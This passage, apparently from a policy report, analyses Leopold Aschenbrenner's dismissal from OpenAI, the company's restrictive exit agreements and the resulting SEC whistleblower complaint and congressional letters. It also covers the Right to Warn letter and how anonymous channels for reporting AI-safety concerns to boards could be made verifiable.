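Many readers of the interview concluded that Aschenbrenner was fired for raising security concerns. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi laid out the reasoning in nine steps, from the letter Aschenbrenner had not signed to his dismissal. He wrote that this could be described as "going outside the chain of command" or as firing a whistleblower under false pretenses. He clearly favored the second description, but warned that he had only Aschenbrenner's side of the story and that parts of it might be missing or wrong.

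Some of thezvi's claims go further than even Aschenbrenner's own account. thezvi writes that OpenAI did not respond to the memo, but Aschenbrenner said that the leaders he showed it to mostly found it helpful. thezvi also writes that several dozen former colleagues confirmed that talking to outsiders about policy was within the company's norms. Aschenbrenner said only that he had spoken to a few dozen former colleagues and that they thought the allegations were insane.

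A stricter version of the argument needs five premises:

1. **Aschenbrenner gave the memo to directors.** Nobody seriously disputes this.
2. **Executives found out and objected.** Only he says so, but OpenAI hasn't denied it.
3. **HR warned him because he had gone to the directors.** This is uncertain. He says it was the reason, but the remarks he attributes to HR are about the memo's content and tone.
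4. **The document he shared would not have cost him his job by itself.** This is contested. He calls the document a non-issue, and OpenAI treated it as a leak.
5. **The earlier warning made the difference.** This is contested, and OpenAI's statement is hard to square with it.

The last two claims are either both true or both false, and both depend heavily on one remark. If someone at OpenAI told him that the memo was why he was being dismissed rather than warned, then the company had said that the leak alone would not have been enough to dismiss him. Without that remark, the claims rest on little more than suspicion. A letter, a recording or a second person from that meeting could establish whether it was made.

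Both sides could conceivably be telling the truth. Bourgeois denied that the concerns raised by the memo's author led to his separation. OpenAI might regard the HR warning as discipline for how he behaved, not for raising the concerns, and so might consider a dismissal based partly on that warning unrelated to them. That distinction would do little to reassure an employee deciding whether to write to a director.

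His own evidence also suggests that OpenAI may have wanted him out because he was on the losing side of the attempt to remove Altman in November, an explanation that neither side puts first. In that case, the memo was a convenient mark against him rather than the cause of his dismissal. The lawyer asked about his loyalty and his conduct during the attempt. The Information called him an ally of Sutskever and noted that the dismissals were among the first staffing changes to surface after Altman returned to the board in March. His recent promotion fits this explanation fairly well because it suggests that the warning had not ended his prospects, but he gave no dates precise enough to show whether the warning came before the promotion.

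None of this affects a narrower conclusion, which needs only the first three premises. If HR formally warned Aschenbrenner for telling directors about a security problem, then OpenAI had already punished him for it, whatever happened later. The company has denied that his concerns led to his departure, but it has said nothing publicly about the warning. This narrower claim is probably better supported, and it is still serious, because seeing a colleague formally warned would be enough to deter most employees from writing to the board.

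Patel raised the best defense of such a warning: Aschenbrenner had gone outside the regular chain of command. Companies sensibly discourage this, because directors can't settle every technical disagreement and managers can't manage if employees take every lost argument to the board. But Aschenbrenner had shown the memo to leaders first and went to directors only after an incident that seemed to him to prove the point. As Patel said, OpenAI's board is supposed to make sure the company follows its mission, so it is odd to treat directors as outsiders. An executive might fairly have asked for notice before the memo went to them, but it is hard to see how that justifies formal discipline rather than a conversation.

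The same two explanations came up again when OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI cited a "breach of trust", while the researchers accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

### What the memo achieved, and what it cost

The memo seems to have succeeded in getting information to directors. It reached at least two of them without an executive editing it, and by Aschenbrenner's account they raised security with management within days. That is roughly how one would want part-time directors to respond to a lead from someone closer to the work.

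It is less clear that anything changed as a result. Aschenbrenner said that executives kept telling him security was their top priority but didn't treat it as one whenever it required serious resources or a trade-off. According to The Star, Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT and was still working to understand the risks. OpenAI's security work is extensive and mostly secret, and outsiders can't check either man's account.

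Sending the memo to the board did not work out for Aschenbrenner, who lost his job. His hedge fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to Goldman, but few employees who lose their jobs can expect to do so well afterward.

Leadership most likely learned what he had done from the directors' own questions. Several leaders had already read the memo, so if a director asked about the same weaknesses, they could easily have guessed the source. There is no sign that he asked the directors he wrote to for protection, or that they shielded him as the independent directors shielded Murati. The directors he wrote to could have commissioned an outside security review, which would have tested his claims without identifying him. They could also have told management explicitly that nobody was to suffer for writing to the board.

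The memo's author had no anonymous way to report his concerns, because OpenAI's hotline didn't open until April 2024, the month the company fired him. Even if it had existed a year earlier, it might not have hidden his identity, because he had already shared the memo around the office. He had also raised the problem with leadership before going to the board, as most people would have advised, so leadership would recognize the memo when the directors brought it up.

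## Exit agreements and the complaint to the securities regulator

Before May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers required departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Most people who left during that period seem to have signed. Aschenbrenner could describe his dismissal on a podcast because he had turned down equity to stay free to speak.

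OpenAI dropped that requirement within a week of the first news report about it. In June 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about other terms in the company's contracts that they said discouraged staff from talking to the government. All of these terms, often called "NDAs" (nondisclosure agreements), restrict different things, and OpenAI gave up some much more clearly than others.

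### Four kinds of promise

- A nondisparagement agreement is a promise not to criticize the company, even truthfully and from public facts. A researcher who has signed one can't post that OpenAI rushes its safety tests, even if she read it in a newspaper.
- A confidentiality agreement is a promise not to reveal the company's non-public information. It leaves the researcher free to call OpenAI reckless, but she can't show anyone the unpublished test results that led her to think so.
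- A consent or notice term obliges an employee to get the company's permission before giving information to the authorities, or to tell the company about any contact with them. Such a term needn't forbid anything. An employee who has to ask first has already told the company that she is about to report it.
- An award waiver gives up money. The SEC pays some whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects, partly because reporting an employer can end a career. An employee who has signed a waiver can still report but gets nothing for the risk.

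OpenAI has good reasons to want confidentiality agreements, given the risk of theft, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) noted that such agreements are standard at many tech companies. A consent term also has some justification, since it lets a company check that nobody is disclosing its lawyers' advice by mistake, but an award waiver is harder to justify.

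### How OpenAI tied silence to equity

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), an article on the news site Vox, made the exit agreement public on May 17, 2024, by describing a copy Piper had seen. The agreement barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper wrote that this was likely worth millions of dollars.

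Five days later, Vox published a second report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, which explained where the company's power over the equity came from. The incorporation documents of the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity required departing employees to sign a general release within 60 days or lose their vested units. A general release is a promise not to sue, and is not very unusual. But according to a former employee's account in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the release OpenAI offered also contained the nondisparagement clause, so employees who wanted to keep their units had to give up their right to criticize the company too.

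In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI's termination documents expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review them and got an email saying that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity", adding that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

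OpenAI could also threaten to keep former employees from selling their units. Because the company was private, employees couldn't sell on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for current and former staff to sell. The incorporation documents gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could take part. When one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped talking about canceling his units and instead told him that he would not be eligible for future tender offers unless he signed.

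An engineer might have units worth $2 million on paper. If OpenAI shuts her out of every tender offer, she still owns them and the company can truthfully say that it has canceled nothing, but she can't turn them into cash.

It is unclear whether OpenAI could have enforced these agreements in court. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and Vox reported that employees who signed got permission to keep equity that had already vested. A judge might well ask what OpenAI had given them that they didn't already have. The company could have answered that the equity had come with this condition from the start. The former employee quoted in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* later got legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. When signing, this person had assumed that the agreement wasn't meant to be read so strictly that OpenAI could sue over a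 true and reasonable remark, because that seemed absurd.

Some people signed without feeling silenced, and some who left quietly may have had no concerns to raise. But few people with seven days and no lawyer can work out that a contract is probably void, and even fewer would risk millions of dollars on that judgment.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. He wrote that he had quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". According to Piper, he confirmed publicly that he gave up what would probably have been a huge sum by leaving without signing, though she didn't give a figure.

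OpenAI says it has never canceled anyone's vested equity, including that of people who didn't sign. By that account, Kokotajlo kept his units. But he could not have known he would when he refused to sign, and OpenAI had told departing staff in its own documents to expect to lose their equity if they didn't sign, so he made a real choice to risk his.

His refusal also made him unusually useful as a witness, because anyone who had signed would have broken the agreement by confirming that it existed. This secrecy clause may be the most effective part of the arrangement, since it kept former employees from discussing their agreements with each other and made it hard for anyone outside, including a director, to find out how many of them had promised to keep quiet.

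### Altman's apology and the release of former staff

On May 18, the day after the first article, Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about canceling vested equity, called this one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running the company, and said "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

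The leaked documents cast doubt on Altman's claim that he had not known about the exit terms. He had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on April 10, 2023, and Vox found three signatures on the page, all his. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the nondisparagement agreement. Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggested Altman did know.

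Altman's claim is possible, since his signature proves that he approved the documents but not that he read them, and chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers. Kwon's position is more awkward because the condition was in a short letter bearing his name. He told employees that the provision had been there since 2019, that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault. If so, someone at OpenAI had known about the problem for weeks before the company addressed it publicly.

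A group of former staff filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit that included a declaration by Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher (Fortune, 2025). Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices and how involved he was in them. The signed documents are better evidence than this declaration, which gives Markov's opinion and was made after he had moved to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

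Altman and other executives took questions about the contract at a staff meeting on May 22, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the employees had signed the contract. It removed the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the clause "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Kwon apologized for "the distress this has caused great people who have worked hard for us".

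In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticize the employee, so it makes some sense that OpenAI would not cancel one on its own. But the exception for these agreements could matter because the employees who get them have usually negotiated, and those in a position to negotiate are often senior. Senior employees would also tend to know the most about what executives told the board.

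OpenAI was less definite about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that "we don't expect that to change". The spokesperson did not promise this, and the statement seems inconsistent with the document in which a former employee was told he would be excluded from tender offers.

### What a departing researcher could say

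A hypothetical researcher leaves OpenAI in April 2024. Her team had cut a safety test short to meet a release date, and she thinks the model was released before anyone understood it. She signs the standard exit papers within the seven days allowed. Her non-disparagement clause isn't mutual, so in May she gets the message releasing her from it. The middle column assumes that her contracts contained the terms the SEC whistleblowers later described.

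| What she does | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that OpenAI neglects safety, citing only news reports | Breaks the nondisparagement promise and puts her equity at risk | Allowed |
| Tells a friend that she signed an exit agreement | Breaks the clause hiding the agreement | Almost certainly safe, since OpenAI has discussed the agreement in public |
| Gives a reporter the unpublished test results | Breaks the nondisparagement and confidentiality promises | Still breaks the confidentiality promise |
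| Tells the SEC that OpenAI misled investors about its testing | Needs the company's consent under the contract, though federal rules protect her if she goes ahead without it | Federal rules still protect her, and OpenAI says its policy does too |
| Tells another agency that the model is dangerous, with no claim about investors | Needs the company's consent, and the SEC's rule doesn't help her | OpenAI says its policy allows it, but the SEC's rule still doesn't help her |
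| Writes to a director about the shortened test | Arguably breaks the nondisparagement promise | Allowed, and confidentiality should be no obstacle, since a director is part of the company |

The release mainly freed her to express opinions. She could now say in public that OpenAI's testing was poor, but she still couldn't share the results that would make her claim credible, which made her easy to dismiss as disgruntled.

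That gap helps explain why the argument continued after OpenAI's apology. In June 2024, current and former employees published the Right to Warn letter, whose first principle was that AI companies should not forbid or punish risk-related criticism. Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024) reports that William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the Right to Warn letter, said its principles came from the exit agreements and Aschenbrenner's dismissal.

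### The letter to the SEC

The whistleblowers' lawyer was Stephen Kohn, whose Washington firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto (KKC), specializes in whistleblower cases. He filed a formal complaint, then wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on July 1, 2024, to press for a quick investigation. The complaint is confidential, but Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, received a copy of the seven-page letter, and his office gave it to The Washington Post (2024). The Post reported on the letter on July 13 and dated the formal complaints to June.

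Nobody has publicly identified who was behind the complaint. Kohn has referred only to "one or more employees or former employees", so there may have been a single whistleblower. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, Kohn (2024) said the complaint asked the SEC to look into both the agreements and any misconduct that employees may have been too intimidated to disclose. The second request could in principle have led the agency to safety problems, but only through securities law.

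The firm's own summary, KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), lists four alleged violations:

1. The nondisparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
2. Employees needed the company's prior consent to disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
3. Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, although the agreements themselves contained securities violations.
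4. Employees had to waive the compensation that Congress created to encourage whistleblowers.

The third allegation is sensible enough, though it sounds circular, because a clause that keeps an unlawful contract secret also hides the evidence. In the trade publication Compliance Week, Nicodemus reported a further allegation, not on the firm's list of four, that employees had to notify OpenAI when they communicated with regulators.

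Kohn also told The Washington Post that the agreements threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade-secret law if they reported violations to federal authorities. One of the whistleblowers told the paper that the contracts sent a message that "we don't want … employees talking to federal regulators."

The letter asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every contract containing a nondisclosure agreement, including those with investors. It also asked for a fine for each improper agreement and a notice telling all past and current employees that they could report violations to the SEC confidentially and anonymously. For staff who had already signed an agreement, the notice might well have been more useful than the fines.

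OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong answered that its whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures", and that the company had already removed nondisparagement terms from its departure process. A protected disclosure is a report that an employer can't legally punish someone for making. Her answer addresses the first allegation fairly well, at least from May 2024 on, but she didn't say whether the contracts had required consent or a waiver of awards.

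Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) noted that the letter sometimes called the agreements "prior NDAs", which left it unclear whether they were still in effect. The whistleblowers' exhibits are confidential, so the public has to rely mainly on Kohn's summary for the consent term and the award waiver. Piper's reporting on the nondisparagement clause is much easier to check because it rests on documents that Vox published.

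### What Rule 21F-17 forbids

The legal basis for the complaint was SEC Rule 21F-17, which the agency adopted in 2011 after Congress told it to encourage whistleblowers. The government's online text of the rule, eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to contact SEC staff directly about a possible breach of securities law. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against that person. The rule exempts agreements that protect certain information about a client's legal representation.

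Under the rule, a company may ask its staff to keep secrets, but it may not use that promise to stop them from talking to the SEC. Once an employee has contacted the SEC, the rule's second part lets SEC staff talk to them without asking the company's lawyers. This part also covers directors, so a director who came to distrust management could use it.

The SEC can penalize a company over an exit agreement without showing that the agreement kept anyone from reporting. The clearest example, and the case most like OpenAI's, is Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska that required some departing employees to waive whistleblower awards. The SEC fined the company $225,000, even though it found no evidence that the wording had discouraged anyone from reporting, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023).

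The Monolith case also shows that the rule applies to private companies. Monolith had fewer than 250 employees and no stock listing. Private companies still sell stakes to investors, and deceiving those investors is illegal, so an employee can have a securities violation to report. Jason Burt, an SEC regional director, said of the case that "both private and public companies" had to understand the rule, CFO Dive reported.

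The SEC announced its settlement with Monolith in September 2023. Monolith had used the offending agreements from February 2020 to early March 2023 (SEC 2023), so it had stopped about six months before the SEC announced the charges. This weakens the argument that OpenAI had nothing to answer for once it had corrected its exit agreements.

The rule is narrower than much of the coverage of OpenAI implied. It protects only communication with the securities regulator about possible securities violations. The researcher in the example above may have one to report if she knows that OpenAI told investors every model completes its safety tests and that hers did not. But the rule doesn't cover her if she only thinks the model is dangerous and nobody told investors otherwise.

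The extent of the SEC's authority is also in some legal doubt. Bishop raised the question in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?* after the agency announced seven more settlements. When companies settle, the SEC doesn't have to defend its reading of the rule in court, so the settlements show only what the agency believes and what companies will pay to avoid litigation. OpenAI could perhaps have afforded to litigate.

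### Past penalties for similar clauses

Most of the terms that the whistleblowers described have a fairly close precedent.

| Company | Term the SEC objected to | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| KBR, an engineering contractor (2015) | Staff needed the legal department's approval before discussing internal investigations with outsiders | $130,000 |
| Activision Blizzard, a video game company (2023) | Departing staff had to tell the company if a regulator contacted them | $35 million, which also settled a separate charge about the company's disclosure controls |
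| Monolith Resources (2023) | Departing staff waived whistleblower awards | $225,000 |
| A unit of JPMorgan Chase, the bank (2024) | Clients signed restrictive confidentiality agreements | $18 million |

The KBR case was the first of its kind, and KKC, the law firm that later acted against OpenAI, represented the whistleblower. KKC's *Rule 21F-17 Violations* presents the case as the precedent for punishing restrictive NDAs. The firm earns its income from such cases, so it has an interest in making the law look settled, but the SEC's record since then supports its account reasonably well.

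None of these sums would have hurt OpenAI much. Vox put the company's value at about $80 billion in May 2024, so even $35 million would have been less than 0.05 percent of it. Chris Baker, a San Francisco lawyer who won a $27 million settlement for Google employees over confidentiality agreements, told The Washington Post that employers had learned that leaks can cost far more than litigation, "so they are willing to take the risk". The whistleblowers probably requested a separate fine for every agreement to make that risk more expensive.

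### The letters from Congress

Three groups of lawmakers wrote to Altman within three weeks. They asked, more precisely than most journalists had, how employees' concerns are passed on within OpenAI.

Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King sent the first letter on July 22, 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024). They asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent nondisparagement agreements, and to remove any other provision that could penalize employees who raised concerns publicly, such as by excluding them from tender offers. They pointed out that OpenAI requires its suppliers to have whistleblower channels and rules against retaliation, and asked whether the company followed the same practices and to whom its channels reported.

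Kwon replied on July 31. According to NDTV, he pledged that OpenAI would not enforce nondisparagement agreements against current or former employees, except mutual ones, and said that employees had ways to raise safety concerns. He mentioned the new Safety and Security Committee, which was then reviewing the company's processes. On tender offers, he repeated that OpenAI had never canceled vested equity and would not do so. The senators had asked about tender offers rather than cancellation because a company can leave a former employee's equity alone and still stop her from selling it.

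The omission is strange because OpenAI had little to gain from shutting former staff out and would have looked terrible doing it. It could have promised not to in one sentence, at almost no loss to itself. The most likely explanation may be ordinary legal caution about giving up discretion in writing, but a former employee deciding whether to speak would have had reason to notice that the promise was missing.

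Grassley wrote on August 1, after his staff had twice asked OpenAI for records in July. Grassley (2024) put three questions to Altman:

- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, and could he have copies of the new ones?
- How many employees had asked since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and had the company let them?
- How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced in the same period, and how had they ended?

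The second question was a way to test whether the alleged consent rule existed. If it did and employees obeyed it, OpenAI would have records of their requests for consent. A lack of records would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that there was no such rule or that employees were afraid to ask.

A spokesperson for the senator told the Post, whose report ran in the Press Herald (2024), that OpenAI had not provided the documents by the time the senator's letter became public. Liz Bourgeois, speaking for OpenAI, said that its policy protected employees' right to raise issues with "any national, federal, state, or local government agency". That protection goes further than Rule 21F-17 requires, since it isn't limited to the SEC or to securities. Bourgeois also said that the company had voided the nondisparagement provisions in May and updated its documents. Altman wrote on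 X the same day that OpenAI wanted current and former staff to "feel comfortable" raising concerns. He added that the company had voided the provisions that gave it the right to cancel vested equity, and that it had never used that right.

Kwon had told the five senators about the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that OpenAI had introduced that spring. In an August 8 letter (U.S. Senate, 2024), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many of those had gone to the board, what had come of them, and whether OpenAI had disciplined any of the employees involved. The answers would show better than any policy document whether employees' warnings reach directors safely.

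Kwon had defended OpenAI by saying that the employee handbook now made clear that staff could report to any government agency. Warren and Trahan also asked which document would govern if the handbook and an employment agreement conflicted. If the handbook allowed an engineer to go to a regulator but her older contract required her to get permission first, a cautious lawyer would probably advise her to worry about the contract, because a company can usually rewrite its handbook whenever it likes.

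Warren and Trahan asked for answers by August 22. OpenAI does not seem to have published any, and the number of hotline reports that reached the board in those first months is still unknown.

### Did the SEC act?

As of December 2026, no SEC charge, fine or settlement with OpenAI over these agreements is publicly known. Kohn told The Washington Post in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not determine whether the SEC had opened an investigation. In Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024), an SEC spokesperson declined to say whether anyone had submitted a complaint at all.

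The SEC's silence is weak evidence for either OpenAI or the whistleblowers, because the agency can investigate for years and can drop a matter without announcing that it looked into it. If the complaint had an effect, it was probably through the senators who read the letter, since OpenAI's reply to one of them contained its broadest public assurance about reporting to government agencies.

### Why promises about outside speech affect the board

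None of the four terms mentions directors, and a defender of OpenAI could say that they have nothing to do with the board. The exit papers applied to people who were leaving, and a confidentiality agreement doesn't stop anyone from telling a company's directors about its business. If directors wanted to hear from a former employee, they could have had OpenAI release her from her promise.

Former employees are potentially among a board's best sources, because they know the work and management can no longer fire them, but directors would have had to know whom to ask. OpenAI's exit papers also gave former employees a strong reason not to say anything critical to anyone, and a nervous person with millions of dollars at stake is unlikely to look for an implied exception for directors. The clause that kept the agreement secret made it harder still for directors to learn of it. If Altman really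 didn't know that the papers threatened people's equity, it is hard to see how directors who depended on him for information would have found out.

The terms also weakened warnings from current employees. If an employee who complains about a shortened safety test can go to a regulator or speak publicly after she leaves, ignoring her is risky, and an executive may think it prudent to pass the complaint to the board. The executive can instead wait for her to give up once she has promised to do neither. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) reported Kohn's view that the safest way to report an AI safety concern is an anonymous complaint to a federal regulator such as the SEC. Few employees will file one, but an executive who knows they can has more reason to deal with the problem inside the company.

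The clause most directly connected to raising concerns with the board got less attention than the nondisparagement promise. The incorporation documents allowed OpenAI, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company", to reduce to zero the vested equity of any employee it fired, according to Vox. Someone in Aschenbrenner's position, fired after sending a memo to the board, could have lost years of earnings along with the job if they had accepted equity. OpenAI says it never used this power and has since given it up. But in 2023, when employees were deciding whether to approach a director, the clause was in the documents that Altman had signed.

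## The Right to Warn letter and anonymous reports to the board

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had released most former staff from their promises not to criticize it. Beyond the freedom to criticize, the employees asked for an anonymous way to report dangers to a company's board, to regulators and to independent experts, and for protection if they went public after anonymous reporting had failed.

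Eleven of the signers worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda from DeepMind. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

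The anonymous signatures seem to reflect fear, though some signers may just not have wanted to argue with colleagues about the letter. thezvi pointed out that the signers were a small share of everyone who had worked at OpenAI. Nanda, who worked at DeepMind and was the only current employee to sign by name, said he had nothing to warn about there and wanted to show that the letter wasn't only about OpenAI.

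Kokotajlo and Ziegler organized the letter, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders with concerns. Kokotajlo said he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety" in 2023, and that Altman claimed to agree but nothing much changed. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group for free. He told Gazetteer SF the week after the letter's release that everybody involved was still worried about legal liability for speaking out.

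### The four principles

The letter ends with four principles for companies to adopt. They are short and fairly loose, and the best guide to them is *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, a commentary by Saunders, one of the signers. He defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in the future. He also distinguishes trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy the company's systems, from other confidential information. The third column of the table follows his reading.

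| Principle | What the company would promise | Information covered | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not to forbid criticism over risks, or punish it through vested equity | Public facts and personal opinions | Anyone |
| 2 | To provide a verifiably anonymous process for reporting concerns | Confidential information related to a concern, including trade secrets | The board, regulators and an independent expert organization |
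| 3 | To support a culture of open criticism | Confidential information related to a concern, except trade secrets | The same three, and the public |
| 4 | Not to punish public disclosure after other processes have failed | All confidential information related to a concern | The public |

Saunders's example for the third principle shows why he separates the two kinds of information. If a company's staff openly discuss how little they care whether its AI makes fair decisions, that discussion is confidential, but revealing it wouldn't help anyone build a rival product.

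### The argument and its weak points

The signers argue that AI companies know things about the dangers of their systems that outsiders don't, and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. They say the companies' own governance won't fix this, and that the law mainly protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers involve nothing illegal. They conclude that employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account and need protected ways to do so, though each step of this argument is open to dispute.

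**Private information.** The signers wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. But Kokotajlo, one of the signers, said on a podcast that nobody needs OpenAI's internal secrets to understand the dangers of AGI, according to Gazetteer SF. In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Casey Newton found just one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in The New York Times' coverage: some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied doing so.

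Newton acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed thin. Hilton gave a better answer in a thread the same day, writing that the public has no good way to tell whether a company is keeping its voluntary safety commitments. He called OpenAI's Preparedness Framework thorough, but said the teams carrying it out might have little recourse if they got too little time. Outsiders can argue from public sources that AGI would be dangerous, but they would need an insider to tell them that someone cut a test short. The Bing complaint is also fairly credible, since Rosie Campbell later testified to much the same thing.

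Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* noted that a company also has a financial reason to avoid a disaster, and that Altman has long argued that putting AI into the public's hands helps people find and correct its flaws early. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, added that staff had always been free to voice worries about AI risk in public, with the support of company leaders, provided they didn't share confidential information. In reply, Ziegler told CNN that commercial pressure to move quickly makes it hard to tell from outside how seriously OpenAI takes its safety commitments. Achiam's point is true, but the freedom he described doesn't let staff share confidential evidence for their worries.

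The signers did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were sufficient, almost certainly referring to arrangements like OpenAI's nonprofit board. Arguably, a board can be better informed without outside help. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposes a team of internal auditors to give directors independent information and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. OpenAI also had a newly formed board and the week-old SSC. But Wainwright left that month, saying that his faith in the nonprofit structure had "significantly waned", and he doubted that the board could control the for-profit.

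The signers claimed only that the board was not enough by itself, so they asked for a way to report concerns to it and to two other recipients.

The simplest objection to the letter is that governments should regulate AI, which would make more dangerous conduct illegal and bring reports of it under ordinary whistleblower protections. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI, accepts this but still recommends extra protection because the risks are new, and it adopts the letter's first principle to provide it. Existing law covers more than the letter implies when a company has misled its investors about a danger, but it still leaves a gap. The legal research group LawAI writes that a bill in Congress would fill the gap by protecting reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety even when the employer has broken no law.

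### What "verifiably anonymous" requires

A company could promise not to punish employees who report under their own names, but such a promise is hard to enforce. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns, and the paper points out that almost nobody could prove otherwise. An employer can't easily retaliate against an anonymous reporter, so the reporter doesn't have to prove the employer's motive.

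In 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC, the employee had first reported internally, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). This suggests that being known to the company is a large part of the danger. It doesn't show that internal reporting is 95% likely to lead to retaliation, because most whistleblowers start internally anyway and a company can only punish people it knows about.

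The signers didn't define "verifiably anonymous", but it naturally means that reporters can check for themselves that the company cannot learn who they are. A promise alone would not meet that standard. OpenAI's October 2024 policy, for instance, forbids staff from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. The rule is sensible, but an employee who already distrusts management has little reason to rely on it and might never find out if somebody broke it.

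To meet the stricter standard, a company would have to deal with the traces a report leaves. An engineer who uses her work laptop may leave a record on the company's network, so the form must open on a personal phone without a work login. An outside firm should run the form, because otherwise the company holds the server's records. But the company hires that firm, and the engineer can't see what the contract allows the company to request. The company could publish those terms and let independent security experts inspect the system. Better still, it could accept reports through software that hides the sender's network address, so the firm would have no address to hand over. The engineer could then use a random password to read follow-up questions.

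None of this stops a manager from working out who wrote the report by reading it. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, 60 of whom work on safety tests. If a report mentions only that a test was cut short, any of the 60 might have sent it. Naming the model might narrow the list to 15, and giving the date of the decision might narrow it to the four people at the meeting. If only one of them objected at the time, the manager could identify the likely author without any server records.

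The details a director needs to check the engineer's claim could also expose her. Two-way messages help somewhat, because she can start with a vague report and add details once she sees how the recipient responds. She could also wait until more people know about the decision, though not if the model is about to be released. Neither option removes the risk completely, so an honest operator would warn her that the channel can hide her connection, but the details she reports could still identify her.

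Recipients also have to know they are hearing from an employee. If the form is open to former staff, who have no company login, competitors and pranksters may be able to use it too. Cryptographic methods can let someone prove they belong to a group without revealing which member they are, but would make the system harder for ordinary users to understand and therefore to trust.

The weaker kind of anonymity is now fairly common. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave four of eight AI companies a 10 for fully anonymous two-way reporting, one a 5 and three a 0. Only one company got a 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives or directors. The grades reflect the institute's understanding of each company's arrangements and don't show that a reporter could verify her own anonymity.

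### Why the report should go to more than the board

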